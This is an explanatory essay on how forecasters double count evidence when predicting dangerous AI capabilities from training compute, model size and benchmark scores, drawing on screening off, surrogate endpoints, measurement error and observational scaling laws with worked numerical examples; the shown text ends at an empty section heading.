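# Double counting compute, model size and training data in forecasts based on AI benchmark scores

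## What does it mean to count the same evidence twice?

Double counting is the error of weighing two pieces of evidence as if they were independent when one already reflects the other. Forecasts about AI are prone to it. Suppose a forecaster is estimating how likely a new language model is to pass a dangerous-capability test, where passing means showing the dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. The forecaster knows how much computation the developer used to train the model and how well the model scored on general benchmarks. Both figures are high, and either alone would be a reason to raise the estimate. But the scores are high partly because of the computation, so a forecaster who raises the estimate once for each figure may be counting the effect of the computation twice.

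Treating reports that share a source of error as independent overstates the evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, call this a long-standing failure of information fusion, the branch of engineering that combines readings from several sensors. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence*, a study of how people weigh legal evidence, found that people who had to combine a large amount of it in their heads made the same mistake and overvalued redundant testimony. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado write that someone who overlooks the dependence between two items double-counts the evidence and then overestimates the probability of the fact in dispute.

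### Training inputs, benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

A model's training inputs are its training compute, its number of parameters, and the amount and kind of its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a language model's training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers often estimate compute as 6 times parameters times training tokens, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

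A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into a single figure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index published by the research group Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on this index.

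Dangerous-capability tests measure abilities that could enable serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and the ability to act autonomously. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for building these tests, separates hazardous knowledge from refusal, because a model may know how to do something harmful and still decline to explain it. The forecasts discussed here concern what a model can do, whether or not it would refuse.

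Scaling laws predict a model's results from inputs such as compute, model size and training data. The best-established ones predict pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token. They use a formula such as loss = a / computeᵞ + h, and researchers fit its constants by training models of several sizes. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular capability will emerge, so a forecaster has good reason to want benchmark scores as well as inputs.

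Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a structure that joins these pieces. In their account compute produces a small set of underlying capabilities, and those capabilities produce both the scores on standard benchmarks and the performance on harder target tasks. Write C for log training compute, θ for latent capability (the underlying ability that scores measure imperfectly), B for the benchmark score and D for the dangerous capability. With θ simplified to a single quantity, the structure is:

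C → θ, θ → B, θ → D

Each arrow stands for a causal influence. Ruan and colleagues found some evidence for the arrows into θ and B. They studied 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models trained by one recipe at several sizes. A single weighted average of the benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and within each family that average rose almost linearly with log compute. The same compute produced different levels of capability in different families, so C affects θ but does not determine it.

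The diagram has no arrow directly from C to D. This reflects the assumption that compute makes a model dangerous only by making it more capable in general. If the assumption holds, someone who knew θ exactly would learn nothing more about D from also knowing C. In that case, θ "screens off" C from D. A forecaster sees only B, not θ, and B screens off C from D to the extent that it measures θ without error.

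### The example in odds

Suppose that 10% of comparable models pass the test, so the odds of passing are 1:9, or one pass for every nine failures. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among models that pass than among models that fail. We update the odds by multiplying them by this ratio. Suppose also that high compute has a ratio of 4 and a high benchmark score has a ratio of 6.

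A forecaster who multiplies by both factors gets odds of 1 × 4 × 6 : 9, or 24:9, a probability of 73%. If the score screens off compute, the correct odds are 6:9, or 40%. The difference comes entirely from the factor of 4, which the forecaster already counted in the 6.

An invented population of 2,000 models, in which the score is a perfect reading of capability, shows where the extra factor goes.

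| Benchmark score | Training compute | Models that pass | Models that fail | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 96 | 144 | 40% |
| High | Low | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| Low | High | 4 | 81 | 4.7% |
| Low | Low | 76 | 1,539 | 4.7% |

Each ratio is correct on its own. Half of the 200 passing models (100) have high compute, compared with an eighth of the 1,800 failing models (225), so the ratio for high compute is 4. High scores occur in 60% of the passing models and 10% of the failing ones, so the ratio for high scores is 6. But of the 240 models with both high compute and high scores, only 96 pass.

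The score's ratio of 6 compares passing and failing models in general, but a forecaster who has already taken account of high compute is considering only high-compute models. Among those, 96% of the models that pass have a high score, but so do 64% of the models that fail, so the score's ratio is only 1.5. The odds are therefore 1:9 times 4 times 1.5, which is 6:9. The result is the same if the forecaster starts with the score, which multiplies the odds by 6. Compute then adds nothing, because its ratio among high-scoring models is 1.

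Multiplying the two separate ratios would be right if compute and score were independent among the models that pass, and also among those that fail. *Parallel evidence schemes*, a University of Dundee guide to forensic evidence, gives this condition for simple multiplication. The table is far from meeting it, because among passing models, 80% of the high scorers have high compute and only 5% of the low scorers do.

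Medicine has the same problem with pairs of diagnostic tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree for reasons beyond the disease, the second test detects a larger share of the infected people who were positive on the first test than of those who were negative. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns that multiplying the tests' separate probabilities leads to incorrect inferences. It instead uses the chain rule of probability, in which the accuracy of each test depends on the results of the earlier ones.

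Most real cases will fall between these extremes. If compute still had a ratio of 1.5 after the score was known, perhaps because the score missed some effects of the extra training, the odds would be 9:9 and the forecast 50%. Shao and colleagues give an exact rule for a simpler setting, taken from the statisticians Clemen and Winkler. When k sources have normally distributed errors with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, together they are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one and a third independent sources. The formula does not apply directly to compute and benchmark scores, because they are not two measurements of the same kind, but it shows that overlap is a matter of degree.

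A forecaster can therefore also discount too much. *Honey authenticity*, on forensic tests for adulterated honey, suggests that when two findings are strongly correlated, a cautious course is to use only one of their ratios. This is right if the findings overlap completely, but otherwise it discards useful information. Shao and colleagues measured this loss in language models, asking each model to estimate a probability from six reports from two sources. When reports from the same source in fact erred independently, following an instruction to count each source once meant ignoring useful information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases of this kind, and on average their answers were further from the exact probability than the answers they gave without it.

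### Three faults that look alike

Someone who objects to a forecast using both compute and benchmark scores may be making any of three complaints. These concern different questions, and a change that resolves one complaint can give rise to another.

Weighting shared evidence twice is a forecasting error that makes a forecast too confident. It happens when a forecaster works out the strength of each piece of evidence separately and then combines them, as in the 73% above. Fitting a statistical model to both predictors at once normally avoids this error, because each predictor is weighted only by what it adds to the other. For example, a logistic regression on the 2,000 invented models would give all the weight to the score and none to compute.

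Adding a redundant predictor makes the weights in a forecasting model hard to estimate. If compute and scores rise almost in lockstep across the available AI models, the data can hardly show how much weight each predictor should get. A large weight on compute and a small one on the score fits about as well as the reverse, and a handful of new AI models can switch which gets the larger weight. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) cites a standard forecasting text as saying that such correlation is a problem for interpreting the individual weights but doesn't affect the model's ability to predict. That slightly understates the problem when data are scarce, and Shmueli also notes that dropping a predictor can reduce the random error in a prediction. The weights become more stable with more data.

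Holding a mediator fixed is an error in causal explanation, where the question is how much additional compute would raise the chance that a model is dangerous. In the diagram, compute acts on D through θ, so θ is a mediator, and comparing only models with equal θ removes the effect under study. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, define overadjustment bias to include adjusting for a mediator or for a measure of one, such as a benchmark score. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that the adjusted estimate is exactly zero when the whole effect runs through a single mediator.

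This happens in the invented population, where 31% of high-compute models pass, compared with 6% of low-compute models. If the groups differ in nothing else, high compute makes a model about five times as likely to pass. Among models with equal scores, however, the pass rates are identical at both compute levels, at 40% for high scorers and 4.7% for low scorers, so compute appears to have no effect. Schisterman and colleagues stress that this bias does not depend on sample size, so an analyst with ten times as many models would still wrongly find no effect, and would be more confident in that result.

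So a forecaster predicting whether this particular model will pass is right to give compute zero weight, but a government using the same numbers to estimate what a cap on training compute would achieve would be badly wrong to do so.

### Models that have no scores yet

All of this assumes that the scores exist. An untrained model has none, and many people want forecasts at that stage. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, mention engineers deciding whether an expensive training run is worth its cost and governments planning regulation. Shmueli illustrates the general point with wine. The barrel helps to explain how good a wine turned out, but it can't be used in a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine.

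*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tying access to AI systems to their level of risk, ranks training compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests in rising order of fidelity and cost, and notes that a developer can measure compute before training begins. Outsiders often can't measure it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that the developers of most leading models no longer disclosed compute, and used the release date instead. Some of their forecasts predict the target test score directly from the input. Others use the input to predict a general capability score, then predict the target from that score. This second method follows the arrows of the diagram and uses the input only once.

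*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a live forecast that also chains the two kinds of evidence. Its model predicts when AI will be able to take over coding at a leading AI company. The model uses test results (the length of coding task that AI systems can complete) to set how much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, such a system would need. The update lists serious weaknesses in this method, including that nobody knows what task length would be enough. But the method does not double count, because it uses the test results to calibrate the compute requirement and not as a separate reason to expect the same thing.

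In the invented population, a forecaster who knows only that the planned model will have high compute should give it a 31% chance of passing. That figure already takes into account how likely the model is to score high. About 74% of high-compute models score high, and 40% of those pass. The rest score low, and 4.7% of those pass, which makes the weighted average 31%. Once the developer has trained and tested the model, the forecaster knows the actual score and should raise the forecast to 40% if it is high or lower it to about 5% if it is low.

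## When does a benchmark score make training compute redundant?

A benchmark score makes training compute redundant when models with equal scores are equally likely to have the dangerous capability, however much compute went into them. Scores in the invented population met this condition exactly, but real scores rarely will. A score measures capability with some error, and compute helps correct for that error. How much it helps depends on how closely compute tracks capability and how reliable the score is.

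### Screening off

In symbols, B screens off C from D when

P(D | B, C) = P(D | B)

for all values of B and C that occur together. The left side is the probability of D for someone who knows both the score and the compute, and the right side is the probability for someone who knows only the score. Statisticians describe this by saying that D is independent of C given B. Compute and D can still be strongly related overall, as they were in the invented population. Nor does screening off have to work in both directions: in that population the score still mattered among models with equal compute.

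The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), he held that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause. Once we know whether that cause is present, the two events are no longer correlated. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. If the pressure drops, a storm is equally likely whether or not the barometer works.

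A benchmark score is like a barometer reading, and latent capability, θ, is like the air pressure. Because θ causes both the score and the outcome being forecast, D, the score would add no information about D if θ were known. But a forecaster has only the score, which measures θ imprecisely. Compute can therefore improve a capability forecast, just as learning that a low-pressure system is on its way can improve a storm forecast based on an imprecise barometer.

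Even an error-free measurement of capability can fail to screen off compute if it is too coarse. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when a common cause has many possible values, grouping them into broad categories does not generally preserve the screening off. Suppose that log compute and capability are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.7. An evaluator measures capability perfectly but reports only whether it is above 0. Among models above 0, those with average log compute have a mean capability of 0.57, while those with log compute two standard deviations above average have a mean of 1.44. A forecaster who has only the reported result should therefore give compute considerable weight, even though the full measurement would have made it redundant.

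### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face the same problem. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a treatment prolongs life, so researchers look for an earlier outcome that can stand in for survival, such as the disappearance of the tumour. They call this outcome a surrogate endpoint.

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate, under which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Prentice's working criterion is that the rate of the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment, given the history of the surrogate. The surrogate must also help to predict the true endpoint. The first condition is the screening-off equation, with compute as the treatment, the benchmark score as the surrogate and D as the true endpoint.

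A strong correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint is not enough. Two cancer treatments might eliminate tumours equally often, but if one has life-threatening side effects, survival will depend on the treatment even among patients whose tumours responded in the same way. Survival can also depend on the treatment when the surrogate is measured too coarsely. If a trial records only whether the tumour disappeared completely, one treatment may produce more partial responses than the other, and patients counted as non-responders may then die at different rates under the two treatments.

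Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. The definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women outside it had very little risk of dying from the disease, but strict enough that women within it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

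Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept. He pointed to a large heart disease trial in which the treated group had markedly better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, but not the expected reduction in deaths. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that his criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to his definition only when the endpoints are binary.

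Economists have since extended the idea to several surrogates at once. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term outcomes into a single number, the long-term outcome they predict. The paper tests this method on the Riverside site of a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. It uses data from three other sites to estimate how employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters predict later employment, then applies that relationship to Riverside. The resulting estimate was close to the long-term effect measured there, with standard errors 35% smaller.

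A forecaster who regresses D on several benchmark scores is building a surrogate index. The index can stand in for D in a study of compute only if Prentice's condition holds. The method also requires what Athey and colleagues call comparability, meaning that the surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. For AI, the relationship between scores and D among older models must still hold for the new one.

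Athey and colleagues also show that researchers can test Prentice's condition if they observe the treatment, the surrogates and the outcome for the same people. They can then check whether the treatment still predicts the outcome after accounting for the surrogates. If one dataset has only treatments and surrogates, and another has only surrogates and outcomes, no pattern in the data can refute the condition. Similarly, forecasters can't tell whether benchmark scores make compute redundant from one table of compute and benchmark scores and another of benchmark scores and dangerous-capability results. They need all three figures for the same set of models.

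### How measurement error leaves a role for compute

A simple model shows how much compute adds when the score is imperfect. Put log compute and latent capability on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

θ = aC + u  
B = θ + e  
D = θ + noise

Here a is the correlation between log compute and capability. The term u is everything else that makes one model more capable than another, such as better data or algorithms, and its variance is 1 − a². The term e is the measurement error in the score. C, u, e and the noise in D are all independent. Since nothing can predict the noise in D, the best forecast of D is the best estimate of θ.

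Before the developer tests the model, the best estimate is aC, which is off by u. The score then differs from that estimate by B − aC, which equals u + e. This difference is partly a real difference in capability and partly measurement error. The share of its variance that comes from u is

k = (1 − a²) / [(1 − a²) + var e]

and the estimate should move by that share of the difference:

estimate of θ = aC + k(B − aC) = kB + a(1 − k)C

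If all the terms are normally distributed, this formula has the smallest average squared error of any estimate from B and C. Otherwise, it has the smallest of any linear estimate. The weight on compute is a(1 − k), which is zero when there is no measurement error, because k is then 1. Any error makes k less than 1, so compute has a positive weight as long as it is positively correlated with capability.

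Research on open models suggests that 0.7 is a reasonable illustrative value for a. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems. In a standard factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. A curve based on the logarithm of parameter count explained 47% of the variance in that factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. This figure is for parameters, and the correlation with compute could be different.

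Kearns's results also support including u. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could explain. Models of the same size therefore differ in ways that affect their scores on many tasks.

The table shows results for a = 0.7. Reliability is the share of the score's variance that comes from θ, here 1 / (1 + var e). "Unexplained variance" is the variance in θ that remains after the forecaster has used the evidence.

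| Reliability | Weight on score | Weight on compute | Unexplained variance, score only | Unexplained variance, score and compute | Reduction from adding compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.500 | 0.338 | 32.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 16.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 8.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 4.6% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

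At a reliability of 0.8, var e is 0.25, so k is 0.51 / 0.76 = 0.67, and the weight on compute is 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.23. Adding compute to the forecast has the same benefit as raising the benchmark's reliability from 0.80 to 0.83. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, that increase would take about 24% more questions of the same kind. At a reliability of 0.95, little error is left to correct, and adding compute reduces the unexplained variance by less than 5%.

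Using a second benchmark also makes compute less useful. Athey and colleagues give the example of education that raises a person's skills, which in turn raise their wage. Researchers observe those skills only through a written and an oral exam. Using both exams leaves less bias than using one, though together they may still miss something. In the model here, averaging two benchmarks of reliability 0.8 with independent errors raises the reliability to 0.89, and the weight on compute falls from 0.23 to 0.14. Errors that the benchmarks share do not average out. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, so a model that handled that format badly could lose marks on every task.

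The value of compute also depends on a. If a were 0.9 and the reliability 0.8, the weight on compute would be 0.51, and adding compute would reduce the unexplained variance by 46%. If a were 0.3 at the same reliability, the weight would be 0.06 and the reduction only 2%. Ruan and colleagues found that capability rose almost linearly with log compute within each model family, so compute may be more useful for comparing models of different sizes in one family than models from different developers.

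But reliability also depends on which models are being compared. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 across all models would have a reliability of only 0.5 in a group whose capabilities had half the spread, because the measurement error would be the same while the differences between models were smaller. A reliability figure from a broad leaderboard may therefore not apply to a comparison of a few leading models.

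### Joint weights and separate weights

The formula gives weight to both predictors without double counting. Suppose a model has C = 2 and B = 1.4, and the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8. Compute alone predicts a capability of 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. The score matches that prediction, so the joint estimate is also 1.4.

The score alone would give an estimate of 0.8 × 1.4, or 1.12. This is lower than the score because, among models in general, a high score is partly due to good luck. Knowing that the model had a lot of compute makes luck a less likely explanation, so the estimate rises back to 1.40.

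A forecaster who estimated the two slopes separately and added the results would get 1.12 + 1.40 = 2.52. On this scale, a capability of 1.40 puts a model in the top 8%, while 2.52 would put it in the top 0.6%. The sum implies an exceptional model, even though both pieces of evidence indicated one that was typical for its compute.

Another way to write the joint estimate shows why it avoids the error:

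estimate of θ = 0.8B + 0.23(C − 0.56B)

The term 0.56B is the expected compute of a model with score B. The joint formula therefore counts only the difference between a model's actual and expected compute. For a score of 1.4, the expected compute is 0.78. The estimate is higher than the score alone would give if the model used more compute than that, and lower if it used less. With average compute, C = 0, the estimate would be 0.94 instead of 1.12. A forecaster who adds separate slopes can never lower the estimate for a high-scoring model on learning that its compute was average.

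Across the whole population, the average squared error is 0.168 for the joint formula, 0.200 for the score alone, 0.510 for compute alone and 0.494 for the sum of the separate estimates. Adding the separate estimates therefore gives more than twice the error of using the score alone, and only slightly less than using compute alone.

This mistake is easy to make when one study reports how capability rises with compute and another reports how well benchmark scores predict capability. A forecaster can combine the two slopes correctly if they also know the covariance of compute and scores, which is 0.7 in this example. The score's slope already accounts for 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, of compute's slope of 0.7, which leaves 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by 0.608, the share of the variance in compute that the score does not explain, gives compute's joint weight of 0.23.

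### Why a weight on compute does not show a separate effect

In this model compute affects D only through capability, yet a regression of D on both predictors gives compute a weight of 0.23. Imperfect measurement alone can produce such a weight, so finding one in real data would not show that compute makes models dangerous in some way unrelated to general capability.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which are correlated because both rise on hot days, though neither causes the other. In a simulated summer of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions,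 the correlation that remained after controlling for heat ratings was statistically significant 92% of the time.

A larger sample makes the false conclusion more likely, because it gives a more precise estimate of a weight that really is above zero. Suppose the noise in D has the same variance as θ. With 77 models, the number Ruan and colleagues used, the estimated weight on compute would typically be about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which researchers would probably not consider significant. With 4,395 models, it would typically be about 11 standard errors from zero.

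The same thing happens with real data on personality. Westfall and Yarkoni analysed 604 people's answers to two questionnaires that both measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait seemed to contribute separately to predicting many kinds of behaviour. When they used a model that allowed for measurement error, these separate contributions almost entirely disappeared.

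That kind of model needs an estimate of reliability. Where there is only one measure of a trait, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and seeing how the result changes. In this example, compute gets a weight of 0.23 if the score is assumed to be perfectly reliable, 0.14 if its reliability is assumed to be 0.9, zero at the true value of 0.8, and −0.23 at 0.7. A researcher who did not know the reliability to within about 0.1 could not tell whether compute had a separate effect, or in which direction. Kearns points out that the method Ruan and colleagues used to extract capabilities from benchmark scores assumes no measurement error specific to each benchmark, so it cannot make this correction by itself.

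A forecaster knows only B, and so should still use the uncorrected weight of 0.23. The corrected weight of zero applies to someone who knows θ. Neither weight is the effect of giving a model more compute, which is 0.7 here.

*Factorization of the Partial Covariance in Singly-Connected Path Diagrams* (Peña, 2021) derives a general formula for the weight on a cause when an analyst holds fixed an imperfect measure of the mediator. The formula also gives 0.23 with the numbers here. The paper also proves that in diagrams like this one, where only one path connects any two variables, holding such a measure fixed can shrink the weight but cannot reverse its sign. So if a regression on a large sample gives compute a clearly negative weight alongside the raw score, this kind of measurement error cannot be the reason, and the diagram must be wrong.

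### When the benchmarks miss a skill

The diagram would be wrong if D depended on a skill that the benchmarks do not test. Helping someone to make a biological weapon, for example, might require working out why a laboratory procedure failed, as well as the general knowledge and reasoning that most benchmarks measure. Athey and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in education. If schooling raises wages through mathematical, language and social skills, a test of only one of these will miss the effects of the others.

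Let s be the missing skill, and suppose D = θ + 0.5s + noise. If s rises by 0.6 for each unit of log compute and is otherwise unrelated to θ, then compute has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, even when the benchmark measures θ perfectly. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.8, the weight rises to 0.30 + 0.23, or 0.53. The 0.23 corrects for error in the score, and the 0.30 accounts for the skill that the score leaves out.

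A skill missing from the benchmark does not always give compute extra weight. Better data and algorithms, which raise θ through u, may improve the missing skill too. If s rises by c for each unit of compute and by d for each unit of u, the weight on compute with a perfect measure of θ is 0.5(c − ad). This is zero when c = ad, that is, when compute and u affect the missing skill in the same ratio as they affect θ. The benchmark alone then predicts the missing skill as well as the benchmark and compute together.

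The weight can also be negative. If c is 0.2 and d is 0.6, the weight is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.42), or −0.11. If two models have the same score, the one trained with less compute must get more of its capability from good data and algorithms. If the missing skill depends mostly on those, that model is more dangerous.

Kearns's results give some reason to expect a benchmark to miss some skills. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, and the preferred statistical model had three main factors instead of one. The third factor was strong mostly in the largest AI models and mattered most for tasks that require several steps of reasoning while keeping track of changes, such as following objects as people swap them. If D required this ability and the benchmark consisted of simpler tasks, larger models could be more dangerous than smaller ones with the same score. Kearns cautions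 that the factors come from observational data and do not establish causation.

Whether a score makes an input redundant also depends on the input. Prentice noted that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, a general benchmark score might make total compute nearly redundant, but a forecaster would still have good reason to consider whether the developer trained the model on a large collection of virology papers.

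Adding questions of the same kind reduces measurement error but doesn't correct for a missing skill. In the example where compute raises the missing skill by 0.6, the weight on compute falls from 0.53 at a reliability of 0.8 to 0.37 at 0.95, and it never goes below 0.30 however long the benchmark becomes. Only a test of the missing skill can lower it further. A researcher can therefore tell which problem is present by lengthening the benchmark and checking whether the weight on compute approaches zero or levels off above it.

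## Do compute and model size improve predictions made from benchmark scores?

Benchmark scores usually predict a model's results on other tasks better than training compute or model size does. A forecaster who already has the scores can still use compute and size alongside them, and needs to know whether adding them makes the prediction more accurate. Most studies have instead tested how well compute predicts in place of the scores.

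### How observational scaling laws leave out compute

The best-known way to forecast from benchmark scores is the observational scaling law, a fitted relation that predicts a target ability from capability measures extracted from the scores of many existing models. Ruan and colleagues devised it because an ordinary scaling law needs several models trained by the same recipe, and most model families contain only three to five. When they fitted compute curves to single families, they usually needed at least five models to extrapolate accurately, and the results were still erratic. For example, the curves for Qwen1.5 and OPT each worked on one task and failed on another.

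Pooling the families gives many more models, but families can differ a lot. BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B, two open models, took similar amounts of compute to train (3.9 × 10²³ and 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, BLOOM scored 31% and Qwen1.5-14B scored 69%.

The method deals with this through three approximate equations. In them θ is a short list of capabilities, not a single number, and D is any target task. (None of the tasks that Ruan and colleagues predicted was a dangerous-capability test.)

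θ = aC + v  
B = g·θ  
logit(D) = b·θ + c

The first equation gives a model's capabilities from its log compute. Each model family has its own a, the capability it gains from each unit of log compute, and its own v, its starting level. The second gives a benchmark score as a weighted sum of the capabilities, with different weights g for each benchmark. The third does the same for the target task. The logit, log(D / (1 − D)), turns a success rate between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit, so the predicted success rate follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises.

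Compute and the constants that differ between families appear only in the first equation. Families can therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but not in what a given level of capability enables a model to do. Two models with the same θ have the same predicted D, even if one took a hundred times as much compute. The equations thus assume, rather than show, that compute adds nothing to the prediction of D once capability is known. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions could fail if benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, which would raise B without raising θ, or if models within one family differ in efficiency.

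To estimate θ, they applied principal component analysis to the scores of their 77 models on eight benchmarks. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component, a weighted average of the scores, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three account for about 97%, and using three components gave the most robust predictions.

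Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so a forecaster can calculate it for any model with scores on those benchmarks, including GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed.

Within most families, log compute explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component, so a forecaster comparing two models from one family would gain little from having both compute and scores. The two lead to different predictions mainly when the models come from different families, and in those cases the equations' predictions always follow the scores.

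### Compute in place of scores

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the results of the 30 trained with more. They then repeated the test with training compute or parameter count in place of the components. The targets included three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models performed at about the level of chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed a benchmark of mathematical word problems from the predictors, because the predictions would otherwise have been too easy.

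The components predicted the larger models' results accurately. Predictions from compute had much larger errors, even on the models used for fitting, and those from parameter count were even less accurate.

This split puts compute at some disadvantage because every held-out model has more compute than any model used for fitting, while its scores may fall within the range already covered, as BLOOM's do. But Ruan and colleagues also moved the dividing line and, in some runs, held out models by their accuracy on the target task instead. In seven of eight such comparisons on the emergent tasks, three components gave lower overall error than compute or size.

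Compute came closest to matching the components when the target was an average over many tasks. It predicted the average reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, the set of reasoning problems that Kearns analysed, perhaps because averaging removed much of the noise. It still failed for the Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still worked well on the emergent tasks. On mathematical word problems, predictions for models answering without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than predictions from compute. Since the formulas were public before the new models came out, nobody could have adjusted them to fit. The check covers only the step from scores to target task, because the forecaster could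 make a prediction only after each new model had been tested on the standard benchmarks.

Pimpale and colleagues made a similar comparison using 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. When predicting a benchmark, they left it out when calculating the first component. They also tried Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

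| Predictor | Typical error on later models (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Log training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Predictions from compute have one and a half times the error of predictions from the first component, so the component is the better choice for a forecaster who can use only one. Its advantage may come partly from the source of the data, because all six benchmarks came from one leaderboard and any quirks in its testing procedure would affect both the predictor and the target.

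These errors do not show how accurate a forecast would be with both predictors. That also depends on whether the two forecasts tend to be wrong about the same models. Let s₁ be the typical error of the score-based forecast, s₂ that of the compute-based forecast, and r the correlation between their errors. If neither forecast is biased, the weighted average with the smallest squared error gives compute a weight of

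(s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

and gives the rest of the weight to the score. If the score screened off compute, the compute forecast would make all the errors of the score forecast plus some unrelated ones of its own. The correlation would then be s₁/s₂, or 0.67 with these figures, and compute would get no weight.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on compute | Error of the combined forecast |
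|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.063 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.068 |

The errors that Pimpale and colleagues found are therefore consistent with compute adding nothing to a forecast that already uses the scores, and also with compute reducing the error by a sixth. The same is true of any study that only compares forecasts from compute alone with forecasts from scores alone. In the simple model with a benchmark reliability of 0.8, compute alone was far less accurate than the score alone, but adding compute to the score still removed 16% of the remaining error.

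### Equivalent FLOPs

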